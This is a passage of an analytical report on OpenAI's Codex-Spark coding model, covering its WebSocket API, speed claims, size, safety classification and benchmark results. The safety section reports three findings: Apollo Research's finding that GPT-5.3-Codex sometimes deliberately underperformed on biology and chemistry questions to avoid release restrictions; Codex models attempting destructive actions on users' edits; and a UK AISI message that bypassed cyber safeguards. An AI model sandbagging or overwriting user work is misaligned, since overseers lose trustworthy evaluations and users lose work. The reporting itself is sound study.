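With this design, the servers did preparatory work once at the start of the task and closing work once at the end, however many tools the model called in between. If all the overhead in the 30-request example came from such work, the 15 seconds would shrink to about half a second. But to benefit, developers would have had to rewrite their software around an unfamiliar pattern of pausing and appending, and OpenAI decided against releasing the design in that form.

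*Commit graph* (Yu, Panasenko and colleagues, 2026), a copy of the change log for Codex's open-source code, gives the dates of these steps. On 13 January, the programmers made Codex reuse one connection while still sending full requests, and a few hours later they let it send only additions. Yu added support for an alternative design on 6 February. A change on 10 February made it possible to enable WebSocket for individual models, and two days later OpenAI released Codex-Spark with the connection switched on by default. The programmers removed the older design on 3 March. Codex therefore contained both designs when Codex-Spark came out, and OpenAI did not specify which one its launch figures describe.

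### What the servers remember

In the version that OpenAI released to developers, a program still sends a separate request for each step, in the same format as before. It adds the identifier of the previous response and includes only what is new. The server looks up the identifier in its memory and finds the rest of the conversation there. For each open connection, it keeps:

- the previous response
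- the earlier inputs and outputs
- the definitions of the available tools
- material it can reuse for generation, such as text it has already converted into tokens

When the test report in the free-shipping example arrives, the server now converts only the report into tokens and adds them to those it already has. It reuses its earlier decisions about which model to use and where to send the request. Some validation steps and safety classifiers process only the new input. Billing and other final work for one request can run during the next, so the developer no longer waits for it.

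The change to the safety classifiers might make them miss more harmful requests, because a request spread over several messages is harder to recognise from the last message alone. Yu and Nathan write that "some" of the classifiers work this way, so others presumably still read the full history. They give no measurements of whether the faster checks miss more.

The new design also removed the conflict with Zero Data Retention. OpenAI's technical documentation, *WebSocket mode*, explains that the server holds the conversation in memory and never writes it to disk. The conversation therefore disappears from memory when the connection closes, after 60 minutes at the latest. If the customer has allowed OpenAI to store responses, the server may be able to load the conversation from storage, which is slower. Otherwise the request fails, and the program has to send the full history again over a new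 connection. A failed request can also erase the conversation from memory, since the server then discards the saved state that the request referred to.

A program can also prepare a connection before it needs an answer. It sends the standing instructions and tool descriptions with generation turned off, and the server processes them so that the first real request can start sooner. If a developer opens Codex and then spends ten seconds typing, some of this processing could happen while they type.

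### What OpenAI's percentages measure

When OpenAI launched Codex-Spark, it reported 80% less overhead for each round trip between Codex and the server, 30% less overhead per token and a 50% shorter time to first token. It credited these reductions to the WebSocket connection and other API changes. It also described changes to how replies stream to the user, how sessions start and how the inference software works. The percentages overlap, so they cannot be added or multiplied.

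The reduction per round trip matters most for an agent that makes many short requests, as in the table above, while the overhead per token matters more for long replies. At 65 tokens per second, a new token arrives about every 15 milliseconds, so a tenth of a millisecond of extra handling per token would be less than 1% of that time. At 1,000 tokens per second it would be 10%, unless the servers could do the handling while the chip worked on the next token. OpenAI published only percentages, not times, so readers can't check how close the real overhead was to half a second per request.

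The new connection may have done little to shorten the time to first token. If the 45% reduction from the first sprint and the 50% reduction at the launch have the same starting point, a one-second wait fell to 0.55 seconds in the sprint and then only to 0.5. Most of the gain would then have come from the ordinary improvements to single requests, and the connection would have helped mainly in other ways. But OpenAI may have measured the two figures on different models or different kinds of requests.

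In April, Yu and Nathan added the results for whole tasks. Companies that tried the connection before its release reported improvements of up to 40%, and OpenAI's documentation gives the same figure for tasks with at least 20 tool calls. This best-case figure could mean that a task that took 100 seconds now takes 60, or that it runs at 1.4 times the speed and takes 71. Yu and Nathan don't make clear which they mean, but InfoQ's *OpenAI Introduces Websocket-Based Execution Mode to Reduce Latency in Agentic Workflows* presents it as a 40% reduction in waiting time.

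Yu and Nathan also report that Codex-Spark reached its target of 1,000 tokens per second in real use, with bursts of up to 4,000. They take the bursts as evidence that the API could keep up with much faster models, but the bursts are weak evidence of the average speed a developer saw. The InfoQ news report expands TPS as "transactions per second", which would measure how many requests the whole service handled, but Yu and Nathan use it to mean tokens per second.

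### Tests by outsiders

The published outside tests all compare the new connection with ordinary web requests (HTTP) on models other than Codex-Spark. Only a few design partners could use Codex-Spark through the API.

InfoQ's developer gave GPT-5.4 and the small model GPT-4o-mini three coding tasks: fixing a failing test, adding a search feature and reorganising part of a program. The models chose their own actions, but the tools returned prepared answers so that tool speed would not affect the comparison. Each setup ran three times. WebSocket cut the average task time with GPT-5.4 by 29%, from 40.8 seconds over HTTP to 28.9, and with GPT-4o-mini by 15%. It also cut the data sent per task by more than 80% with both models.

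The WebSocket connection probably did not cause all of the 29% time saving, so the test supports OpenAI's figure less strongly than the equivalent speedup of 1.41 times suggests. Average time to first token with GPT-5.4 fell by only 0.14 seconds per request, from 1.25 seconds to 1.11. Over about ten requests, that explains roughly 1.5 of the 12 seconds saved. The WebSocket runs also received 29% less data, 343 kilobytes instead of 485, and the type of connection should not affect how much a model writes. GPT-5.4 may have written less, or finished in fewer steps, in the three WebSocket runs. The drop in data sent is more reliable, because it follows directly from not repeating the history.

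Sending less data also explains little of the speedup on a normal internet connection. The 144 kilobytes saved in GPT-5.4's tasks take about 0.1 seconds to upload at 10 megabits per second. On a connection a hundred times slower, they take more than 11 seconds. InfoQ's developer became interested in the problem on a flight, where an agent's growing requests began to time out. But for most users, the benefit must come mainly from OpenAI's servers no longer repeating work.

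A smaller test isolates the effect of the connection better because it uses short, fixed requests. openai-oxide's *Benchmarks*, published by the developers of a library for OpenAI's API, compares the two methods on GPT-5.4, with the HTTP connection already open. One request took 1.01 seconds over HTTP and 0.71 over WebSocket. Two linked requests took 2.36 and 1.43 seconds, and five quick ones took 5.81 and 3.23. WebSocket therefore saved 0.3 to 0.5 seconds per request, close to the invented half second of overhead in the table. However, some of the difference may come from how the library handles HTTP. A competing library completed the two linked requests over HTTP in 1.64 seconds, and WebSocket saves only 13% compared with that.

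Companies that make coding tools also reported improvements, of up to 40% at Vercel and up to 30% at Cursor, according to the InfoQ news report. Cline, which makes a coding agent, tested GPT-5.2-Codex and found an improvement of about 15% on simple tasks and 39% on complex ones that involved many files, with 50% in the best cases. Opening the connection slightly delayed the first reply, but the time saved on later requests quickly made up for it.

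The gain is therefore small when a task needs only one or two requests, because there is little history for the servers to skip. It is also small when most of the time goes to something other than overhead. In the earlier example of a project with two minutes of tests, the task took 136.5 seconds with the fast model, of which six were overhead. Removing 80% of the overhead would save less than five seconds, or under 4%. Writing a long web page in a single reply would benefit even less.

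The outside tests probably understate the benefit for a fast model handling many short requests. GPT-5.4 generated text far more slowly than Codex-Spark, so the same time saving made up a smaller part of its total time. If the connection saves 0.3 seconds per request, the low end of the openai-oxide results, 30 requests save nine seconds. That is about 8% of the 107 seconds in the first column of the table and 43% of the 21 seconds in the second.

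### The same connection for other models

OpenAI built these changes for its other models too. On the day of Codex-Spark's release, it announced that WebSocket would soon become the default for all models in Codex. Eleven days later, on 23 February, it made WebSocket connections available to all developers using the Responses API, according to its *Changelog*. From 17 March, Codex's code defaulted to WebSocket for every model whose provider supported it, and by late April most of Codex's traffic to the API used it.

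OpenAI was also speeding up its GPU-based models. On 3 February, before Codex-Spark came out, it announced that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex now ran about 40% faster for API customers. It had changed the software that ran the models, but not the models themselves. Developers could therefore get some of the benefit of OpenAI's speed work without using Cerebras chips or a smaller model.

Other companies can copy the approach because it depends on keeping the conversation in the server's memory, not on OpenAI's particular chips or models. When InfoQ's developer compared providers, only OpenAI offered such a connection for text-based coding agents. The AI company xAI now describes the same arrangement in its *Advanced API Usage*, including the name `previous_response_id`.

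OpenAI has since made the connection do more than save time on repeated work. A single connection can now carry up to 16 responses at once, so an agent can follow several lines of work in parallel or split one conversation into two. With GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, developers can also send a correction over the open connection while the model is still working, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*.

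## The smaller model: design, working style and safety review

OpenAI explained the software around Codex-Spark in some detail but disclosed very little about the model itself. It called the model "a smaller version of GPT‑5.3‑Codex" and said it handled only text and had a context window of 128,000 tokens. Cerebras (2026) described the model in nearly the same words. Neither company disclosed the parameter count, the architecture (for instance, whether the model was dense or a mixture of experts), the number of bits per weight or the training method.

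Both limits affected everyday work. OpenAI and Cerebras recommended Codex-Spark for refining user interfaces, but a developer couldn't show it a screenshot of a misaligned button and had to describe the problem instead. The context window was large enough for small edits but tight for long sessions. Almost half of the coding-agent requests that Xie and colleagues collected were longer than 128,000 tokens, and many sessions began with over 100,000 because of tool descriptions and standing instructions. Those requests came from several coding tools, so they don't show how often Codex-Spark users reached its limit. OpenAI planned larger fast models with longer contexts and other kinds of input.

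### Guesses about its size

Xie and colleagues write in passing, without giving evidence, that Codex-Spark has the same architecture as GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's open model with about 120 billion parameters. The claim fits the advertised speed, since Cerebras ran GPT-OSS-120B at 1,735 tokens per second, but other model sizes would also fit. Cerebras can spread a larger model over several wafers, although each additional wafer adds a delay to every token. By May 2026, Cerebras was offering a preview of GLM 4.7, an open model with 355 billion parameters. Xie and colleagues also present Codex-Spark as an example of designing a model and a chip together. That is odd if they are right about the architecture, because OpenAI released GPT-OSS-120B in August 2025, four months before it signed its contract with Cerebras.

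Still, their figure shows why a small model suits a chip with little memory. At one byte per weight, a model with 120 billion parameters fits on three wafers with 12 GB to spare, and a fourth wafer would add 44 GB for users' KV caches. A model ten times larger would need 28 wafers for its weights alone. Smaller models also usually have fewer layers, so each token passes through fewer steps.

### Was it distilled?

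Many reports call Codex-Spark a distilled model. *Distillation* means training a small model, the student, to imitate a large one, the teacher. *速度不敵智慧？* (林, 2026) describes Codex-Spark as a "distilled small model", and the developer blog post *GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark* (2026) calls it a "distillate" of GPT-5.3-Codex.

In the classic method, both models read the same text. At each position, the teacher calculates a probability for every token that could come next, and the student does the same. The training software measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are and slightly adjusts the student's parameters to bring them closer. It repeats this over a huge number of tokens. A common measure of the mismatch is

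$$L = -\sum_{v} p_{\text{teacher}}(v)\,\ln p_{\text{student}}(v)$$

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens $v$.

Suppose both models have read the online shop's code up to the comparison that decides whether shipping is free. The teacher gives "greater than or equal to" a probability of 90%, "greater than" 8% and "equal to" 2%. The student gives them 50%, 40% and 10%. The mismatch $L$ is then 0.74, and it would fall to its minimum of 0.38 if the student matched the teacher's probabilities exactly. The student learns more from these probabilities than from ordinary training text, because they also show how plausible each alternative was, not only which token came next.

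A student model can also learn from the teacher's finished work. The teacher attempts thousands of coding tasks, the developers discard the solutions that fail their tests, and the student trains on the rest as ordinary text. Either way, the student has fewer parameters and can't reproduce everything the teacher does. Its performance tends to drop more on rare problems and long tasks than on routine ones.

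Neither OpenAI nor Cerebras used the word "distilled" when they announced Codex-Spark, so the label is an inference. It is reasonable because distillation is a standard way to make a small model, and OpenAI has internal safety rules for models that it distils. But the phrase "a smaller version" could also describe a small model trained from scratch on similar data, or GPT-5.3-Codex with parts removed and the rest retrained.

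### Small edits, no automatic tests

By default, Codex-Spark made minimal, targeted edits and ran tests only when the user asked. OpenAI said this "lightweight" style came from tuning the model for speed.

However, small edits save time mainly for the developer, who has less to read. At 1,000 tokens per second, the model writes a 200-line change in about two seconds and a 20-line change in 0.2. At a normal pace, a developer reads 200 lines in about six minutes and 20 lines in a little over half a minute. But the developer also has to consider what the model left unchanged. In the free-shipping example, the shopping-cart page might contain the same faulty comparison in a message that tells customers how much more to spend. A minimal edit would fix the test and leave the message wrong.

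Skipping tests saves much more time. In the earlier example with two minutes of tool time, it would remove most of the 136.5-second wait. But an agent that runs tests can use a failure to fix a mistake before the developer sees the change. Without tests, Codex-Spark could report a finished change that didn't work, leaving the developer to discover the problem. A developer could avoid this by asking for tests in each request, but would lose the time saved.

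OpenAI also said that users could interrupt or redirect Codex-Spark while it worked. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Debuts First Model Using Chips From Nvidia Rival Cerebras* (2026) reported that they could give it a different coding job without waiting for it to finish the current one. Interrupting the model saved the time it would have spent on a wrong approach, but only if someone was watching and noticed the problem. Codex-Spark could finish a 500-token edit in half a second, before anyone could react, so interrupting was more useful between the steps of a longer task than during a single edit. OpenAI advertised the same ability for the larger GPT-5.3-Codex.

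When a developer and a model edit the same files, one can overwrite the other's work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report for the larger model, states that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's edits. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user who made conflicting changes, and rewarded the model for leaving those changes in place. OpenAI did not specify whether Codex-Spark had this training. Codex provides some protection by blocking network access and confining edits to the project folder by default. Those restrictions are part of the agent software, so they presumably applied to Codex-Spark too, but they don't protect unsaved or uncommitted work inside the folder.

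### The "High" threshold

OpenAI's announcement has one paragraph on safety. It says Codex-Spark had the same safety training as OpenAI's main models, including training related to cyberattacks. After its standard tests, OpenAI concluded that the model had no "plausible chance" of reaching the High threshold in cybersecurity or biology.

That threshold comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a policy for AI abilities that could lead to severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The policy covers three areas and sets two levels in each, High and Critical. A model needs adequate safeguards before release if it reaches High, and during development if it reaches Critical.

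| Area | What counts as High | GPT-5.3-Codex | Codex-Spark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Removing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Treated as High, as a precaution | No plausible chance of High |
| Biology and chemistry | Giving people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat | Treated as High | No plausible chance of High in biology |
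| AI self-improvement | Helping OpenAI's researchers as much as a strong mid-career engineer assigned to each of them would | Below High | Not mentioned |

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that it "hits 'high'", as Fortune (2026) reported, but according to the system card, OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold and could not rule it out. The model had passed the minimum scores on all three of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, which OpenAI considers necessary but not sufficient for High. It improved most clearly in simulated attacks on computer networks, where it succeeded in 80% of the scenarios, compared with 53% for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. But it solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios in a separate test by the security company Irregular.

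OpenAI's conclusion about Codex-Spark is believable, because the full-size GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short of High only two months earlier and the smaller model was weaker at coding than GPT-5.3-Codex. Speed may complicate this, because a faster model can make more attempts in the same time, and OpenAI's network test counts a scenario as solved if one of 16 attempts succeeds. If each attempt has a 5% chance and the attacker has time for four instead of one, the chance of at least one success rises from 5% to about 19%. But repeated failures could alert the defenders, and usage limits would restrict the number of attempts. OpenAI did not say whether it considered speed.

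The Framework requires a full review only for releases that have a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold and whose risks an earlier safeguards report doesn't already address. It also says that a model distilled from one below High ordinarily needs no extra safety measures. If OpenAI distilled Codex-Spark from GPT-5.3-Codex, that exemption would not apply, because OpenAI was treating the larger model as High. OpenAI therefore needed another basis for its conclusion, presumably the standard tests.

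### Safeguards that depend on the classification

OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, so it added several safeguards besides training the model to refuse harmful requests. An automated classifier detected conversations about cybersecurity and passed them to a second model, which assessed whether the content was dangerous. OpenAI could send risky requests to a less capable model and tracked suspicious behaviour by account. Users who often did high-risk security work had to verify their identity to keep full access.

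OpenAI acknowledged that these checks can also interfere with legitimate work. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the second model caught 89% of the dangerous responses, but only 24% of the responses it flagged were dangerous. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, took about ten hours to write a single message that got around the checks. With up to 200 tries per request, the message worked on 78% of a set of forbidden requests.

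OpenAI did not say which of these checks it used for Codex-Spark. The Framework did not require the High-level safeguards for a model below the threshold, but OpenAI may have applied some of them anyway. The API now applies extra automated checks to models classed as High or Critical in cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, while Codex has different ones. Leaving out a check that must finish before the user sees a reply would have made Codex-Spark respond faster, although OpenAI never gave that as a reason.

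### No separate system card

There appears to be no system card for Codex-Spark and no published safety assessment of it by outsiders. The GPT-5.3-Codex card, which OpenAI published a week before releasing Codex-Spark, doesn't mention it. OpenAI's one paragraph on safety gives no test scores, so readers can't tell how far below the thresholds Codex-Spark was.

A classification below High doesn't explain the missing card, since OpenAI had published one for GPT-5.2-Codex. The Framework promises to disclose the scope of testing and the results in each area for "major deployments", and OpenAI may not have counted a preview for Pro subscribers and a few partners as a major deployment. In December 2025, however, OpenAI said it was evaluating each new model as though it could reach High in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*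 (2025). Publishing the results for Codex-Spark would have shown why it could not reach that level.

Outside tests of GPT-5.3-Codex are a poor substitute for tests of Codex-Spark, because a smaller model can behave differently. Still, Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately did badly on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry. In some cases its written reasoning mentioned avoiding restrictions on its release. If Codex-Spark did the same, its low scores would be weaker evidence of low ability. No published result shows whether it did.

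OpenAI assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, the full-size model it later ran on Cerebras chips, as High in cybersecurity, a classification it did not give Codex-Spark.

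## How much faster it was and what accuracy it lost

OpenAI compared Codex-Spark with the larger GPT-5.3-Codex on SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench 2.0, two fixed sets of automatically graded programming tasks. Codex-Spark's best scores were about 6 percentage points lower on SWE-Bench Pro and 19 points lower on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Its speed advantage is less clear, as published figures range from 1.37 to 15 times faster. All of these results date from February 2026.

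### What the two benchmarks ask for

SWE-Bench Pro tests whether a model can make a change to a real software project that the project's own programmers once made. Deng, Da and colleagues (*SWE-Bench Pro*, 2025) built the tasks by searching each project's history for two successive versions where the second fixed a fault or added a feature. The model receives the older version, a description of the problem, a list of requirements and, where necessary, the names that new functions must have. It then has to produce a *patch*, a set of changes to the code.

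To get credit for a task, the model's patch must pass every test in two groups. Tests in the first group fail on the older version, so passing them shows that the patch works. Tests in the second group already passed on that version, so passing them again shows that the patch broke nothing else. If the free-shipping mistake were a task, the first group would include the test with an order of exactly 50 euros, and the second would include a test that shipping is still charged on a 20-euro order. The model's score is the share of tasks it solves at the first attempt.

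The free-shipping fix, however, would be too small for SWE-Bench Pro, which leaves out changes of fewer than ten lines. The average reference solution changes 107 lines in four files, and Deng and colleagues estimate that a professional could need hours or days for some tasks. The benchmark therefore mostly tests Codex-Spark on work that OpenAI intended for the larger model. But the tasks come with much more detailed instructions than a developer would normally type.

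The benchmark has 1,865 tasks, 731 of them public. Models can score much lower on a company's private code than on the public tasks. GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the public tasks in the original tests but only 15.7% of 276 tasks from start-ups' private code.

Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests whether an agent can complete tasks by typing commands. Its 89 tasks include compiling code, training models and configuring systems. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) explains that each task has a written instruction, an isolated computing environment, a set of tests and an example solution. The tests check the state of the environment after the agent finishes. The score is again the share of tasks solved.

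### A wide gap on Terminal-Bench

Codex-Spark scored 58.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, while the larger GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.3%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has yet another new coding model*. GPT-5.1-Codex-mini, an older small model, scored 46.1%. Codex-Spark failed almost twice as many tasks as GPT-5.3-Codex (41.6% compared with 22.7%).

Codex-Spark's score corresponds to 52 of 89 tasks. With so few tasks, its standard error is about 5 points, so another set of 89 similar tasks could easily have moved the score that far. The 19-point gap to GPT-5.3-Codex is too large for the choice of tasks to explain. The lead over GPT-5.1-Codex-mini is only 11 tasks and less certain, although Cerebras states that Codex-Spark also beat that model on SWE-Bench Pro.

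The agent software also affects the score, so results from different test set-ups are hard to compare. In *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), the newer model GPT-5.5 solved 21 of 36 Terminal-Bench tasks, or 58.3%, with the benchmark's own simple agent. That is practically the same as Codex-Spark's score, but it doesn't show that the two models were equally good.

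### OpenAI's SWE-Bench Pro chart

For SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI published a chart of accuracy against time per task, with several points for each model. The points differ in *reasoning effort*, a setting that controls how much intermediate reasoning the model writes before it acts. Higher effort usually means more tokens, a longer wait and a better chance of success. In Codex, effort levels range from low to "xhigh" (extra high).

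新智元 published a reading of the chart in September that puts Codex-Spark at 47% to 51% in one to two minutes and gives three separate points for GPT-5.3-Codex. It doesn't label the points by effort, so most of the last column below is inferred from their order.

| Model | Time per task | Accuracy | Reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex-Spark, fastest | about 1 min | 47% | probably low |
| Codex-Spark, slowest | about 2 min | 51% | probably xhigh |
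| GPT-5.3-Codex | 3 min | 51% | probably low |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 9 min | 56% | medium or high |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 16 min | 57% | xhigh |

The last point is the best supported. Neowin's *OpenAI debuts GPT-5.3-Codex* reports that the larger model scored 56.8% on the public tasks, and AI Stats' *SWE-Bench Pro* lists that score at xhigh effort.

The Decoder read the same chart as showing two to three minutes for Codex-Spark and 15 to 17 for GPT-5.3-Codex. This matches the other reading for the larger model but differs by about a minute for the smaller one. The two readings would be consistent if Codex-Spark's slowest point were a little above two minutes. The difference is enough to change the estimate of how much faster Codex-Spark was at equal accuracy.

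The difference between 51% and 57% is about 44 of the 731 public tasks, so The Decoder was generous in also writing that Codex-Spark matched or nearly matched the larger model's accuracy in those two to three minutes. GPT-5.3-Codex had already reached Codex-Spark's level after three minutes, not 16.

The larger model, GPT-5.3-Codex, gained 5 points of accuracy between three minutes and nine, but only one more in the next seven minutes. A developer willing to wait nine minutes would therefore have got almost all of its accuracy. Comparing Codex-Spark with the 16-minute point makes Codex-Spark look better than comparing it with the 9-minute one.

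OpenAI estimated all of these times with its duration formula rather than measuring them, and it didn't publish the token counts, prefill speeds or tool times it used. When VentureBeat asked about latency for its article *OpenAI deploys Cerebras chips for 15x faster code generation*, OpenAI replied that it couldn't share specific numbers. The comparison between the two models is probably more reliable than either model's absolute times, as long as OpenAI treated tools and network overhead the same way for both.

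The accuracy scores also come from OpenAI, and an outside check exists only for later models. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that GPT-5.4 solved 54.7% of the tasks when re-run in Codex, compared with the 57.7% OpenAI had reported. GPT-5.4 mini solved 50.7% instead of 54.4%, and its score dropped to 38.3% when Codex was replaced with the simple agent from Terminal-Bench. If Codex-Spark's scores were also 3 or 4 points too high, GPT-5.3-Codex's probably were as well, which would leave the gap between them about the same.

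GPT-OSS-120B, the open model whose architecture Xie and colleagues believe Codex-Spark shared, solved only 16.2% of the public tasks when Deng and colleagues tested it, at least 30 points below Codex-Spark. Agent software may explain part of this difference, since their agent stopped after 50 steps. OpenAI had also not trained GPT-OSS-120B specifically for Codex. If the two models did have the same architecture, training and agent software must account for the whole difference.

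Codex-Spark's accuracy didn't stay competitive for long, even among small models. On 17 March, less than five weeks after Codex-Spark's release, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 nano and reported a score of 52.4% for it. The Center for AI Safety re-ran the test in Codex and got 52.1%.

### Fifteen times faster, or 1.37

The claim that Codex-Spark was 15 times faster appeared in the metadata of OpenAI's announcement page, a short description that search engines and other websites display, but not in the page's visible text. The wording was "15x faster generation", which also appears on the Product Hunt page *GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark*. News sites repeated the number, but some left out "generation", the word that limited the claim, as in OODA Loop's *OpenAI's new Spark model codes 15x faster than GPT-5.3-Codex*.

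The number matches the ratio of generation speeds, since 1,000 tokens per second is 15.4 times the 65 that Yu and Nathan give for OpenAI's earlier flagship models, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. But OpenAI described the larger model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as 25% faster than GPT-5.2-Codex. If that improvement applied to generation speed and GPT-5.2-Codex ran at 65 tokens per second, GPT-5.3-Codex ran at about 81 and the ratio was closer to 12.

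The day after the release, the developer Nicholas Van Landschoot objected to the claim in a long post on X. He summarised his method on the forum Hacker News, where he writes as nvanlandschoot. He took the points from OpenAI's SWE-Bench Pro chart, found settings at which the two models had similar accuracy, and compared the times. He calculated that Codex-Spark was about 1.37 times faster.

The rounded values in the table give a ratio close to Van Landschoot's 1.37. Both models reach 51%, Codex-Spark in about two minutes and GPT-5.3-Codex in three, so the ratio is 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5. A ratio of 1.37 would put Codex-Spark at about 2 minutes and 11 seconds, which agrees with both published readings of the chart. But rounding means the ratio could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.3, if "two minutes" covers 1.5 to 2.5 and "three minutes" covers 2.5 to 3.5. The second decimal place in 1.37 depends on reading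 the chart very precisely, and the times on the chart were themselves estimates.

The 15 is more likely to come from the ratio of generation speeds than from 新智元's explanation, a comparison between Codex-Spark and the larger model at its highest reasoning effort. The metadata mentions generation, which normally means the speed at which text appears. The chart does contain a ratio close to 15, since the larger model's 16 minutes is 16 times as long as Codex-Spark's fastest point, but that would compare a 57% score with a 47% one.

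Both numbers can therefore be right, because one describes how fast text appears and the other how long a task takes. Two things can shrink a 15-fold advantage to 1.37. Tools, prefill and network overhead take time that faster decoding doesn't reduce. Codex-Spark also needed high effort to reach an accuracy that GPT-5.3-Codex apparently reached at low effort, so it may have written far more tokens. Suppose the larger model takes 180 seconds and Codex-Spark 131, at 65 and 1,000 tokens per second. Either explanation could produce those times alone:

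| Explanation | Time for everything except decoding | Output of GPT-5.3-Codex | Output of Codex-Spark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow tools | 128 s | 3,400 tokens | 3,400 tokens |
| Long reasoning | 60 s | 7,800 tokens | 71,000 tokens |

OpenAI hasn't published the token counts that would show whether slow tools or long reasoning was the main cause, and it was probably a mixture. The speed increase to 1,200 tokens per second that Willison quoted would have saved about half a second per task if the cause was slow tools, and 12 seconds if it was long reasoning.

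Comparing the models at equal accuracy is also of limited use, because their curves meet only around 51%, at the top of Codex-Spark's range and the bottom of the larger model's. Codex-Spark took longest at that setting, so a developer in a hurry would have run it at low effort instead. When each model ran at its fastest, Codex-Spark took one minute and the larger model took three, so Codex-Spark was about three times faster and lost 4 points of accuracy. For the interactive work that OpenAI had in mind, this comparison is more useful than the figures of 15 or 1.37.

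### Is equal accuracy the right test?

Several developers on Hacker News rejected the premise of Van Landschoot's comparison. They argued that OpenAI had said openly that the model was smaller, and that companies routinely advertise a small model as faster than a large one without adjusting for accuracy. Many everyday tasks don't need GPT-5.3-Codex at its highest effort. If Codex-Spark is good enough for most of them, a developer can accept some failures, try again and still finish sooner. Another user, solarkraft, had expected Codex-Spark to gain speed only by losing accuracy, and was surprised that it had any advantage at equal accuracy.

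How much time a developer saves by trying Codex-Spark first depends on how long it takes to notice a failure. Suppose a developer gives every SWE-Bench Pro task to Codex-Spark for one minute, then passes the 53% it fails to GPT-5.3-Codex for nine minutes. If automatic tests expose every failure immediately, the average is 1 + 0.53 × 9 = 5.8 minutes per task, compared with nine for the larger model alone. If the developer has to spend five minutes checking each attempt, the averages are 13.4 and 14 minutes, so starting with Codex-Spark saves only 0.6 minutes per task.

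Codex-Spark compares much better on easy tasks. If it succeeds 90% of the time and the other numbers stay the same, the average time with five minutes of checking is 7.4 minutes. The larger model would probably also need less than nine minutes for easy tasks, so the real saving would be smaller than the difference between these figures. Running Codex-Spark repeatedly on the same hard task is less promising, because a model that fails once for lack of ability will probably fail again.

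So the objection holds for routine edits, which OpenAI recommended the model for. Developers would most have wanted to know how often Codex-Spark got a ten-line change right compared with GPT-5.3-Codex, but neither of OpenAI's two benchmarks measures routine edits.

### Timed runs

A few people timed the model on real tasks. In a demonstration recorded by OpenAI, Codex-Spark wrote a snake game in 9 seconds, while GPT-5.3-Codex at medium effort took nearly 43, according to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark Now Running at 1K Tokens Per Second*. Codex-Spark was almost five times as fast, but the task suits a fast model because it consists mostly of writing new code, and this was a single run that OpenAI chose to show.

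The most informative outside test comes from the user postalcoder in the Hacker News thread *GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark*. The agent had to name 52 untitled video files, all episodes of the children's series Bluey. It made transcripts, searched the web for episode descriptions, matched the two and wrote file names and other details. The times exclude transcription.

| Reasoning effort | Codex-Spark | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.2 |
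|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 s | 64 s | 184 s |
| Medium | 41 s | 110 s | 320 s |
| Xhigh | 69 s | not given | not given |

At matching effort settings, Codex-Spark was 3.2 and 2.7 times faster than GPT-5.3-Codex. These ratios are close to the factor of three between the fastest points on OpenAI's chart, although the task is very different. The speedup again depends heavily on the comparison. Codex-Spark was eight or nine times faster than GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released only two months before, but at xhigh effort it took slightly longer than GPT-5.3-Codex did at low effort.

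Postalcoder gave no accuracy score, so it is unclear whether the faster runs named the episodes as well as the slower ones. Some of Postalcoder's remarks suggest that the speed came with drawbacks. Codex-Spark had to be told to follow standing instructions that the larger models followed without being told. It also filled its context window quickly, so Codex frequently had to condense the conversation. Codex did this once during the xhigh run, which may have made that run longer.

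Willison, who had access before the release, asked Codex-Spark and GPT-5.3-Codex to write the code for a drawing of a pelican riding a bicycle. Codex-Spark was significantly faster, but it drew an orange duck partly merged with the bicycle, while GPT-5.3-Codex at medium effort drew a recognisable pelican. One drawing from each model is weak evidence, but this is one of the few early comparisons in which readers could judge the quality for themselves.

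In a reply to Van Landschoot, a developer called pplar39 reported a speedup of about five times. The developer's project, written in the programming language Rust, had 207 files and about 39,000 lines. The developer had been building it mainly with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and spent a day giving Codex-Spark similar work, such as writing tests and reorganising single files. Tasks that had taken Claude three or four minutes finished in less than one. The developer noticed no loss of quality on well-specified work, but found Claude clearly better when the problem was ambiguous or involved the whole codebase.

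Pplar39 thought, plausibly, that the result fell between 1.37 and 15 because real coding sessions consist largely of writing out something already specified. But the three numbers aren't directly comparable, because the other two compare Codex-Spark with OpenAI's own models, while this one compares it with another company's model running in different agent software. The developer didn't name the Claude model or its settings, so a slow configuration could account for much of the difference.

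The dozen or so tasks were also of the same type, but not identical. Without a record of individual times or a check of the results, the figure of five is one person's impression after a day with a new tool. pplar39 more or less acknowledged this by calling it "not a controlled benchmark".

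## Use, retirement and the full-size model that replaced it

Some developers used Codex-Spark alongside a larger model. The larger model worked out what to change, and Codex-Spark made the changes that needed little judgement.

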